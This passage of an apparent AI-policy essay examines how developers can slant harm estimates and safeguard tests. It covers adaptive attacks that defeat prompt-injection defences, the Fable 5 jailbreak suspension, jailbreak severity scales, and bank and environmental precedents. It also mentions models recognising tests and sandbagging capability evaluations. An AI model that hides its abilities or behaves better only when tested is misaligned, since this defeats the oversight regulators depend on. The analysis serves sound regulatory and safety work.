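The choice of experts gives a developer even more freedom. When Parry and colleagues asked experts about the risk of a large outbreak, the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200. A developer that knows the experts' published views could pick a panel likely to give a low figure. It could also commission several estimates and submit only one. If each independent estimate has a 20% chance of falling below the ceiling, the chance that at least one of five does is 67%.

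Reporting the median instead of the mean can also lower the figure, as with Righetti's epidemic estimates.

Finally, a developer can split the total harm across several products. If an assistant adds 18 deaths a year and the ceiling is 10 per product, the developer might offer it as two products that each add 9. A ceiling for each scenario has the same weakness, because attacks by individuals and by small groups could count as one scenario or two. US regulators of rocket launches used to set separate risk limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. According to Koessler and colleagues, they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million to simplify licensing. A single limit also removes any advantage in moving a risk between categories.

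### From twice the ceiling to below it

Small changes to several inputs can bring an estimate of harm below the ceiling if they all lower it. In this invented example, the ceiling is 10 additional deaths a year. Analysts first estimate that there are five attempts a year, that an assistant raises the chance of success from 0.5% to 1.3%, and that each success kills 500 people. On these estimates, the assistant adds 5 × 0.008 × 500 = 20 deaths a year. The developer then revises three inputs.

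| Input | First value | Revised value | Reason given | Deaths added if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 5 | 4 | Nobody confirmed one of the suspected plots | 16 |
| Added chance of success | 0.8 points | 0.6 points | Attackers could use a rival model, so the baseline is 0.7% | 15 |
| Deaths per success | 500 | 400 | The median of the experts' answers replaces the mean | 16 |

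With all three revisions, the estimate is 4 × 0.006 × 400 = 9.6 deaths, and the assistant passes. No input changed by more than a quarter, and any two of the revisions alone would have left the estimate at 12 or more. A reviewer examining each revision separately would find a respectable reason for it, including the use of the median, which is a common way to combine experts' forecasts.

Changes of the same size in the other direction would give six attempts, an added chance of one percentage point and 600 deaths per success, or 36 additional deaths a year. The developer's figure of 9.6 is at the bottom of the range, which should make a regulator more suspicious than any single input would.

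### How German banks estimated their own risk

Bank regulation provides a large real-world test of this incentive. Banks must fund part of their lending with their owners' capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. The international Basel II rules, introduced in 2007, let banks calculate the required amount with their own risk models. A bank needed less capital if it estimated that a borrower was less likely to default.

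Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the 45 German banks that chose this approach. Supervisors approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's risk estimates determined its capital for some loans but not for others. Some firms also borrowed from two banks at once, one under each system, and both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default within a year. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they determined capital.

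In every year from 2008 to 2012, more borrowers defaulted on loans under the new system than the banks had predicted. The same banks' predictions for their other loans were about right or slightly too high. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of the model-based loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

The errors were largest where banks had the most to gain. Slightly lowering the estimated default rate saves the most capital on loans that already look safe. In the group with the lowest estimates, loans defaulted at nearly nine times the predicted rate. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower risks for the same firm. Yet banks charged higher interest on the model-based loans, which suggests they knew these loans were risky.

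The underestimates came mainly from new loans. Banks did not significantly lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system, and supervisors would probably have noticed if they had. Part of the explanation may be innocent, because a bank tends to win business from the borrowers its model rates too favourably. Behn and colleagues do not allege outright fraud, but they think the interest rates are evidence that banks were aware of the problem.

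Supervisors had approved every model and required banks to validate it each year. But they had to check hundreds of models one at a time, so they had fewer loans for each comparison, and they could not see the interest rates on those loans. An AI regulator would have much less evidence. The study covered tens of thousands of loans, some of which defaulted every year, but there are no engineered epidemics to compare with a developer's forecast.

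### Openings in a robustness test

Developers can get a high robustness score by preparing for attacks they have already seen. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but most failed more than 90% of the time against the adapted attacks. One defence, trained on earlier attacks, failed 2% of the time on a fixed test and 96% of the time against the adapted ones.

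Most of the 12 defences were meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a user's AI system reads. The two aimed mainly at jailbreaks did no better, and attacks on them succeeded at least 96% of the time. The researchers who designed the defences need not have cheated, because an honest researcher who uses a weak test gets the same flattering result as a company that chose the test because it was weak.

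Nasr and colleagues did not measure how hard it is for a novice to break these defences. They assumed attackers had large computing resources, and some of their attacks used information an ordinary user might not have, such as a filter's confidence score. They think filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers.

A developer can also choose weak attackers. In a subset of cases, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a human red-teaming competition collectively succeeded every time. Timm and colleagues tested a commercial model, Grok 4.5, and found a similar gap between random prompts and an expert's prompts. A developer that knows its safeguards usually last seven hours can also order a five-hour test.

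The choice of requests can make a similar difference. xAI claimed an answer rate close to zero for Grok 4, but *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes a rate of 14% on AgentHarm, a public test of harmful tasks for AI agents. Both figures may be correct because the tests measure different things, so a developer that can choose its own test can publish the lower figure.

Developers can also tune safeguards to individual test requests. Grok 4 began to refuse a dangerous request that it had answered a week earlier, and the post's author found signs that xAI was now filtering certain words. A word filter can let a developer pass a test item it had failed, even if a reworded request still gets through. xAI's reasons for the change are unknown, and the model also sometimes refused without a filter.

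A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. Test requests often have a recognisable style, and a model trained on many of them could learn, without anyone intending it, to refuse requests in that style more reliably than equivalent requests from real attackers. The post on xAI raises the possibility that models notice tests and behave better in them, but it discusses tests of a model's goals rather than its safeguards and offers no measurements.

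A model could also distort a harm estimate by detecting a capability test and performing below its ability, which is called sandbagging. Experts would then set p_pre, the chance of success with an unprotected assistant, too low.

### The Volkswagen software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a clear precedent for a product that behaves differently when tested. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that software in the cars detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. The cars met the standard in the laboratory, but in normal driving some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

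Repeating the official test exactly would have given the same clean result. In *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) credits researchers at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation, with first raising questions about the cars' emissions. EPA and CARB then investigated and demanded an explanation. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, about seven years after the first of the cars went on sale. That month, EPA announced it would screen for such software in its compliance checks.

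The AI equivalent would be a classifier that becomes stricter when requests come from a known tester's account or closely match a public test set. Outsiders would have to use ordinary accounts and write new requests to detect this.

### Which kind is easier to detect

A rigged safeguard test is easier to expose because anyone with access to the model can check how it behaves by trying new requests. A jailbreak that works repeatedly is strong evidence against a claim that none exists. Outsiders may still have trouble if the developer bans their accounts or changes the model before someone else can confirm the result.

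Recalculating a slanted harm estimate might not reveal the slant. In the three-change example, an outsider who used the developer's inputs would also get 9.6 deaths. The dispute would be over whether there are four attempts a year or five, and a year without an attack would be compatible with both.

The difference also affects enforcement. US law prohibits devices that defeat emissions controls, so the authorities could point to Volkswagen's software as a violation. In 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. A prosecutor would find it much harder to prove that choosing four attempts instead of five was a crime.

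The bank study suggests a way to look for slanted estimates. A firm's chance of default is the same whichever bank estimates it. Similarly, for a given scenario, the number of attempts without AI and the deaths from a successful attack are the same whichever AI developer estimates them. A regulator could collect these figures from every developer and check whether they are lower at developers close to the ceiling. This check would not show which figure is right, and it would miss a slant that all the developers share.

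### Remedies and their limits

Secret test sets prevent developers from training on the exact requests. But testing a hosted model sends every request to the developer's servers, where the company may be able to log and study it, so the regulator would need new requests for each test. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice badly chosen requests, such as those that Chouldechova and colleagues found in an earlier study. Although the test should be secret, human attackers should receive full details of the defences, as Nasr and colleagues recommend, because real attackers may learn them.

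Outside testers have less reason to be lenient, provided the developer does not choose and pay them. If the developer does, a testing firm that finds few weaknesses may get more work. Testers also vary in skill, so a regulator would have to set a minimum standard for them as well as a minimum number of hours. Even if skilled testers fail to break the safeguards, someone else might succeed.

For harm estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest using a larger and more varied set of outside assessors, and having different people estimate different parts of the calculation. In the three-change example, one group could estimate the number of attempts, another the chance of success and a third the deaths, so no group would know how close the total was to the ceiling. But whoever selects the groups can still influence the result, and separate groups may miss connections between the parts, such as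 the same attackers being good at several steps of an attack.

A regulator could also set some inputs itself. If it fixed attempts at five and deaths per success at 500, the developer in the example could pass only by halving the added chance of success, from 0.8 to 0.4 percentage points. That change would be much easier to notice than three small ones. But an error in the regulator's figures would affect every developer at once.

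Fixing some inputs may also lead banks to game the others more. Under one version of the Basel II approach, banks estimated only the chance of default and regulators supplied the remaining inputs. Banks that estimated more of the inputs had lower capital requirements but higher losses, as one would expect if discretion makes gaming easier. In the last three of the five years, though, the banks that estimated only the chance of default underestimated it more than the other banks did. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks with other inputs to adjust had less need to understate this one. They also doubt that models supplied entirely by supervisors would solve the problem, since banks would adapt to those models as well.

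The later Basel III reforms set minimum values for banks' estimates of default risk. They also limit how far a bank's own model can lower its capital requirement below the level set by a simpler standard method. An AI regulator could similarly limit how far a developer's own estimate of harm can fall below a standard calculation. If the limit were a quarter and the standard calculation gave 20 deaths, the developer could not report fewer than 15.

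Publishing the assumptions would let outsiders try other values and see which assumptions determine the result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies' commitments had become weaker over time. Developers should therefore also publish any changes and the reasons for them, because outsiders cannot otherwise easily tell a legitimate update from a lowering of standards. Details that would help attackers should go only to the regulator. Publication may also reveal little if the calculation is too complex to review. Many banks, for example, had more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters.

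A regulator could require developers to meet both a harm ceiling and a safeguard score, but the harm estimate depends partly on the result of the safeguard test. In the earlier example of four novices a year, a developer might tune its safeguards to delay testers by 40 days but real attackers by only 10. It would then get a good score and a harm estimate of 6 additional deaths a year, when the true figure was 54. This would be harder if separate teams produced the two measures using different requests. The combined rule would also block every model that fails either requirement, including Model B from the opening example, which adds no harm.

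## The Fable 5 suspension and ratings of jailbreak severity

In June 2026, a safeguard test and a harm test led to opposite conclusions about Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to US officials.

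On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties. Americans could still use both models under the order, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone that evening.

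Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 after deciding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for them. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after a suspension of almost three weeks.

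### The government's reasons

Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the bypass look minor. Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his letter, though he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. His department declined to comment on the letter. The explanations reported in the press imply quite different tests.

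The simplest explanation for the suspension is that a bypass existed. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes the administration's description of a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". On this account, a working bypass reported by a reliable source was enough to justify suspending Fable 5.

Two days after the order, a senior official gave another reason, blaming the company's "recklessness" in addressing the vulnerabilities, which the official said had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). CNAS reports that the department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. If these accounts are right, the government was judging the company's conduct, and its standard was closer to a repair deadline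 than to a residual-harm or safeguard-performance target.

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. The report has a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. But that fear would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to selected partners. It would also explain the nationality rule, which makes little sense as a defence against misuse in general, because an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality.

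### Anthropic's marginal-risk argument

Anthropic replied on the evening of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which describes the bypass as narrow and the vulnerabilities as few, minor and already known. The company argued that other public models could find them without any bypass. Its later tests supported this. Anthropic reported on 30 June that GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8 could also find the flaws described in Amazon's report, and that all eight models it tried could write the same exploit demonstration.

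If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, the bypass creates no marginal risk. Five of the eight models were Anthropic's own earlier releases, but the argument does not depend on them because the other three came from rival companies. Hoefer also reports that at least one security researcher who saw the Amazon work considers it defensive research and rejects the word "jailbreak".

However, the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, and the same technique might have exposed more serious ones in other code. Anthropic also reports only that other models could find these flaws, without comparing how quickly or reliably they did so. Speed is part of uplift, and it would matter to an attacker searching thousands of programs.

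Anthropic's description of the bypass also changed. Its first statement described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and did not mention an exploit. By 30 June the company had disclosed the exploit demonstration but still called the behaviour routine defensive work. Yet Anthropic's later list of what Fable 5's classifiers aim to block includes exploit development, under "high-risk dual use". The safeguards therefore arguably should have stopped this type of output, even if it added no harm. A demonstration is not necessarily a usable weapon, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write this one.

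### Each test applied to every model

Hoefer warns that enforcement decisions become precedents, which can add up to a rule before anyone sets out to write one. This is a reason to ask what each side's test would do if regulators applied it to every developer.

Anthropic was defending its own product when it claimed that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments", but independent evidence supports the claim. FAR.AI's test found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the same search found none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and so puts the cost of finding one at more than $14,200. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

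Fable 5 would also have failed a rule against any bypass, even without Amazon's discovery, and the rule would have kept it off the market from the start. CNAS notes that, according to the model's documentation, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days. Anthropic maintains that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but the rule would cover narrower ones too.

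If the real objection was to Anthropic's response, the general rule would be milder, and might require a developer to fix a reported bypass or withdraw the model within a set number of days. Developers could comply with that, but without a severity threshold they would have to treat even trivial bypasses as emergencies. The length of the deadline would also matter. The order came three days after Fable 5's release, whereas the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has a month to respond to rising risk.

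Anthropic's test has the opposite weakness. If a bypass needs no repair whenever another model gives the same help, no developer needs stronger safeguards than those of the worst-protected capable model. Universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 are easy to find, so any other developer could argue that withholding help Grok 4.5 can give prevents little harm. Each developer might be right about its own model, but if all of them relaxed their safeguards, an attacker blocked by one model would have many others to try.

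Anthropic didn't propose going that far. It said its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market, a relative standard that leaves open whether those models' risks are acceptable. Neither Anthropic nor Lutnick gave an estimate of expected harm, so nobody could have checked Fable 5 against a residual-harm target even if one had existed.

### The 99% repair

Before the controls ended, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier and reported its performance, saying that it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is a company's summary of a government view. If the old safeguards were already that strong, weak overall robustness can't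 have been the reason for the suspension.

By Anthropic's own argument, the repair prevented almost no harm. When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could identify the same vulnerabilities. Someone who uses the Amazon technique may therefore get much the same answer from Opus 4.8, while the classifier now blocks programmers' harmless requests more often. A 99% rule would have required the same kind of repair to Model B in the opening example.

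The repair could still be worthwhile if the technique would have worked on harder code, where Opus 4.8 cannot replace Fable 5. The 99% figure does not show whether it would have, because it measures only how often the classifier stops the technique. It also covers only a known attack, and an attacker would try variations.

### Anthropic's severity scale

After the suspension, Anthropic argued that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. The draft would give each jailbreak a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical").

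The level depends on four scores. CNAS independently proposed four axes, most of which match these scores. The last column gives the nearest quantity in a harm model.

| Anthropic's axis | Question | Nearest CNAS axis | Nearest quantity in a harm model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Unlocks | Uplift |
| Breadth | On how many kinds of attack does it work? | Universality | Number of routes to harm |
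| Ease of weaponization | How much work remains for someone who knows the technique? | None | Evasion cost and attacker's effort |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Diffusion | Share of attackers who have it |

CNAS's remaining axis, depth, separates jailbreaks that work for one reply from those that keep working while an AI agent carries out a long task.

The scale combines elements of the two targets. Like a robustness score, it starts from a demonstrated failure of the safeguards, and two of its axes describe how easily attackers can find and use that failure. It also includes capability gain, the main thing a robustness score lacks. But a rating doesn't estimate how many people will attack, and it covers damage only roughly, through the severity of what the jailbreak unlocks.

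Developers add the four scores to get an initial level, as SecurityBrief UK explains. Anthropic describes the levels as exponential, with each several times more serious than the one below, so adding scores can be consistent with expected harm being a product. If each point on an axis stood for a tenfold increase, adding points would be equivalent to multiplying the quantities, because 10ᵃ × 10ᵇ = 10ᵃ⁺ᵇ. But no power of ten equals zero, so a sum cannot express that a jailbreak with no capability gain adds no harm. The draft therefore has a separate rule that if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

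On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would be rated CJS-0. If officials believed that it unlocked more than other models offer, the dispute would depend on one experiment, running the technique on harder code and giving the same code to other models. CNAS recommends that government bodies reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it against a range of models. Someone other than the developer should do this because, under the zero rule, one favourable judgement can cancel the other three scores.

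Under the draft, reviewers may raise the final level above the calculated one but may not lower it, which partly guards against leniency. They may raise it, for example, when a jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes worse in combination with another. The rule limits discretion only after scoring, so it does not prevent a biased score for capability gain.

The definition of gain may also underrate some jailbreaks, because it emphasises whether the output helps specialists and not only novices. That emphasis fits the concern that skilled people will misuse a uniquely capable model. But a jailbreak that made thousands of novices moderately competent might score low on gain and still cause a great deal of fraud or extortion.

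### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the role of the baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In the example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it in December 2021. Today, every scanner detects it. The scores below are invented to show the arithmetic, except for two that come from the draft. The draft gives a breadth of 0 to any technique that works on only one vulnerability, and it sets today's capability gain at 0.

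| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 1 | 1 |
| Result | Total of 7 | Scoring stops at CJS-0 |

The model does the same thing in both columns, and a block-rate test would record the same failure, but the alternatives to using the model have changed. The lower rating is reasonable in this example because defenders have had years to repair their systems and attackers no longer need the model to find the flaw.

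A rating could also fall while the danger rises. Suppose only one model can find an unrepaired flaw, and 10 attackers have the jailbreak needed to use it for that. A rival then releases an unprotected model that can find the same flaw, and 1,000 attackers use it. The jailbreak now gives attackers no ability they can't get from the rival model, so its rating drops to CJS-0, even though about a hundred times as many attackers can find the flaw. The new rating correctly describes what repairing the jailbreak would achieve, but a regulator who read it as a measure of public danger would be badly misled.

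Ratings therefore need a date and a list of the tools used for comparison, and someone has to revise them up as well as down. If the rival later protected its model well, the old jailbreak might become valuable again and deserve a higher rating.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released the first version of its own framework for rating jailbreaks. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the framework is meant to provide a common method for measuring the severity of attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards, so that developers can see which weaknesses need attention.

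Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens the framework to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System and reports that it grades a jailbreak's capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft.

Any such framework also needs a way to combine the grades, and simply adding them can give the same total to jailbreaks that differ greatly in how much they help attackers. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the other three axes totals 7, as does one that scores 4 for gain and 1 on each of the others. The first gives attackers little they lacked, while the second gives them expert-level help. One remedy would be to let capability gain set a ceiling and a floor for the final rating. The ceiling would keep a jailbreak with little gain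 out of the top rating, however broad or easy to use it is, and the floor would keep one with a large gain from getting the lowest rating merely because it is narrow or hard to use.

Such limits would bring a rating closer to a harm test, but the rating would also depend more on how uplift is measured and which baseline is used. The Forum's members all have an interest in low ratings for jailbreaks of their own models, so they should not be the only ones who measure uplift.

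### What a rating can settle

Severity ratings help developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first, since they cannot fix them all at once. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Minor bypasses can wait for a routine update. CNAS wants the government's response to vary with severity too, from requiring a fix to restricting access to verified users or ending public access. It also suggests helping likely victims strengthen their own systems, which a robustness score would not measure.

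An agreed rating would have made it harder for the government to justify suspending a model over a CJS-0 finding, and equally hard for Anthropic to resist a suspension over a CJS-4. But it would not have resolved the official's complaint about the company's conduct, or any worry about Chinese access to Mythos.

A set of ratings also does not give a total severity. If each level were five times as serious as the one below, 25 jailbreaks at CJS-1 would be as serious as one at CJS-3. Anthropic's draft does not specify this multiple, and its only rule for combining findings is an option to raise the level when several work together. A developer could leave dozens of minor jailbreaks open, each correctly rated, without anyone calculating their combined effect. Any total would also omit jailbreaks that only criminals know about, because those have no rating.

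A regulator could turn the scale into a rule, such as requiring that any jailbreak rated above CJS-2 be fixed within seven days. This would be a safeguard-performance target that gives more weight to dangerous failures and avoids recalls over trivial ones. But choosing CJS-2 over CJS-3, or seven days over 30, means deciding how much harm to accept. Unless someone estimates the deaths or financial losses that correspond to each level, the public could not tell how much harm that is.

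## Harm targets and performance standards in other fields

Since the 1970s, regulators of air pollution and nuclear power have had to decide how much harm to accept, and several have published a figure. The US Congress largely replaced one health-based standard after it led to very little regulation. US nuclear regulators set a harm target for accidents but not for sabotage.

### A health standard for air pollution

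The US Clean Air Act of 1970 contained something close to a residual-harm target. Section 112 required EPA to list hazardous air pollutants, meaning those likely to increase deaths or serious illness, and to limit emissions of each to a level that protected public health with "an ample margin of safety". The law did not quantify that level.

Over the next 20 years, EPA listed eight pollutants and regulated seven of them. EPA's *Residual Risk Report to Congress* (1999) attributes the slow pace to the amount of data needed to list a chemical, very short deadlines after listing, and disagreements over how to assess health effects. EPA also thought it had to base the standards on health alone.

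That was a problem because nearly all the listed pollutants cause cancer and have no known safe dose. If every exposure carries some risk, a standard based only on health seems to require zero emissions, which could close whole industries. EPA faced this problem in 1975 with vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics. It estimated that uncontrolled plants caused from less than one to 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living around them. In 1976 it required plants to cut emissions by about 95%, the reduction the best available technology could achieve. That would leave at most about one cancer a year, but EPA did not say whether that was acceptable.

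An environmental group sued, and EPA agreed to propose stricter limits. EPA took no final action on the proposal for more than seven years, then withdrew it in 1985. A second group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, then went to a federal appeals court, arguing that EPA had to ban all emissions if it could not identify a safe level.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), the D.C. Circuit rejected both sides' readings of the law. It ruled that Congress had not required zero emissions, but that EPA could not substitute available technology for a finding about health. EPA's lawyer had told the court that if a pollutant was known to cause harm at 100 parts per million, the agency could set the limit at 99, provided that was the lowest feasible level and going lower would cost far too much.

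The court required EPA to decide first what risk was acceptable, considering only health. "Safe" did not have to mean free of risk, and the judges noted that few people consider driving a car unsafe. EPA then had to set a standard that added an ample margin of safety, and at this step it could consider cost and feasibility.

The D.C. Circuit also warned that drawing a straight line from known harm at high doses down to low ones will show a danger at even the smallest dose, whether or not there is evidence of one. A harm model for AI misuse has the same property, because multiplying a guess at the number of attackers by a guess at their success rate always gives some expected deaths.

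### The numbers for cancer risk

EPA chose its numbers two years later, in a set of rules for benzene. Its *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) describes four options for judging acceptable risk. One limited total cancer cases to one a year. Two limited the lifetime risk to the most exposed person, either to 1 in 10,000 or to 1 in a million. The fourth judged each case separately.

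EPA combined them. It presumes a risk is acceptable if the most exposed person's chance of getting cancer from the pollutant is no more than about 1 in 10,000. It then tries to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million, taking cost into account. Neither number is a rigid limit. EPA explained that it could set the goals precisely but could not estimate risks as confidently.

For plants making ethylbenzene and styrene, the most exposed person's cancer risk was 2 in 100,000, and about one cancer was expected nationwide every 300 years. EPA required no further controls because they would have cost about $200,000 a year and reduced emissions by less than 1%. For benzene storage tanks, where the highest individual risk might have been as much as 4 in 10,000, EPA tightened the rules to reduce that risk to 3 in 100,000.

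Nobody could verify one additional cancer every 300 years by counting patients, so EPA by convention calculated the risk to someone who breathes the highest modelled concentration 24 hours a day for 70 years. This exposure is unrealistic, but it gives an upper bound that the true risk is unlikely to exceed, and the same assumption applies to every plant.

A regulator of AI misuse could also set conventions for harm models, but would have trouble finding an equally safe upper bound. The number of people who might attempt an attack has no limit comparable to the 24 hours a day that a person can spend breathing polluted air.

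### Technology first, then residual risk

Congress changed the approach in 1990. It listed 189 pollutants itself, one of which EPA later removed, and ordered technology-based standards for the industries that emit them. In a category with at least 30 plants, existing plants must limit emissions at least as well as the average of the best-performing 12%. By October 1998, EPA had issued standards for 53 categories and expected them to cut emissions by about 1.1 million tons a year by 2002.

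This was much faster than regulating seven pollutants in 20 years, but the type of standard was not the only difference. Congress had also listed the pollutants itself, a step that had been one of the main obstacles.

The amended law sets an especially concrete performance standard for the ovens that turn coal into coke. According to the text published by GovInfo, the US government's document service, a coke plant could avoid risk-based limits until 2020 by meeting strict technical limits. These had to allow leaks from no more than 3% of oven doors in most cases, and no more than 16 seconds of visible emissions each time workers loaded an oven. An inspector can check both at the plant. The same section also calls for a strategy to reduce cancers caused by hazardous pollutants from stationary sources by at least 75%, but an inspector cannot check that reduction at a plant.

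Congress kept a harm test as a second stage. After the technology standards take effect, EPA has to assess the remaining risk and tighten the standards if they do not provide an ample margin of safety. The statute now also includes the 1 in a million figure, for example in the test for whether EPA may remove from its list a category of polluters that emit cancer-causing substances.

The second stage does not always lead to stricter limits. EPA set technology standards for makers of synthetic organic chemicals in 1994, as it recounts in a later proposal to review them. According to CaseBriefsCo's summary of *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, EPA then found that nobody faced a lifetime cancer risk above 100 in a million, the level it presumes acceptable, and in 2008 the D.C. Circuit upheld its decision to leave the standards unchanged.

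An AI regulator could copy this sequence by requiring every developer to match the best-protected models, then estimating the harm that remains. In the FAR.AI test, that would have required Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to catch up with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without anyone having to estimate the number of attackers. But the air pollution reviews come years after the technology standards, and by then an AI model would probably be obsolete. AI safeguards also face people looking for ways around them, which chimney filters do not.

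### Safety goals for nuclear reactors

The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986. The idea came from the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, according to Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*. The 1986 policy statement, *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants*, has two numerical health objectives:

- For an average person living within about a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
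- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Using the US death rates applied at the time, the first objective equals about 0.5 deaths per million people a year and the second about 2 per million.

Travers notes that the statement was not a regulation. It mainly influenced the guidelines for deciding when to order safety improvements at existing plants. In 1990 the Commission told its staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough" (quoted in NRC, 1998), but operators do not have to prove that their plants meet them.

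Predicting deaths from an accident requires assumptions about the weather, evacuation and where people live, so NRC staff often use two engineering measures instead. The first is the chance of severe damage to the reactor core, with a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The second is the chance of a large release of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate, with a benchmark of 1 in 100,000.

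If a large early release happens once in 100,000 years, and each release gives an average person living nearby a 5% chance of prompt death, that person's yearly risk is 0.00001 × 0.05, or 5 in 10 million, which just meets the first health objective. This kind of arithmetic can turn a harm target into a pass mark for a safeguard, as in the calculation for Model A. The nuclear calculation is easier because the 5% depends on physics, medicine and evacuation rather than on what an attacker decides to do.

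Evidence can also show that plants are missing the core damage benchmark. The accident precursors of the 1970s implied one case of severe core damage per 430 years of reactor operation, more than 20 times the benchmark rate.

The stand-in, preventing core damage, has gradually become important in its own right. In 2000, NRC staff proposed making it a safety goal rather than just an objective. According to NRC (2000), the existing goals covered risks to life and health but not the Commission's policy of preventing such accidents, which can do enormous damage without killing anyone nearby.

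The goals also use yearly averages. In the 1998 paper, NRC staff suggested that a separate limit might be appropriate for temporary conditions when the risk can be much higher, such as maintenance with less cooling water than usual in the reactor system. A ceiling on AI misuse would need to account for similar short-term increases in risk after a new jailbreak appears.

### Sabotage and the design basis threat

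The 1986 statement explicitly excludes sabotage and the theft of nuclear material from the safety goals because the Commission said it had no basis for measuring these risks. The Commission added that it intended to do everything necessary to keep them at their present, very low level. Describing the risks as very low is hard to reconcile with having no basis for measuring them, since the description requires at least a rough estimate.

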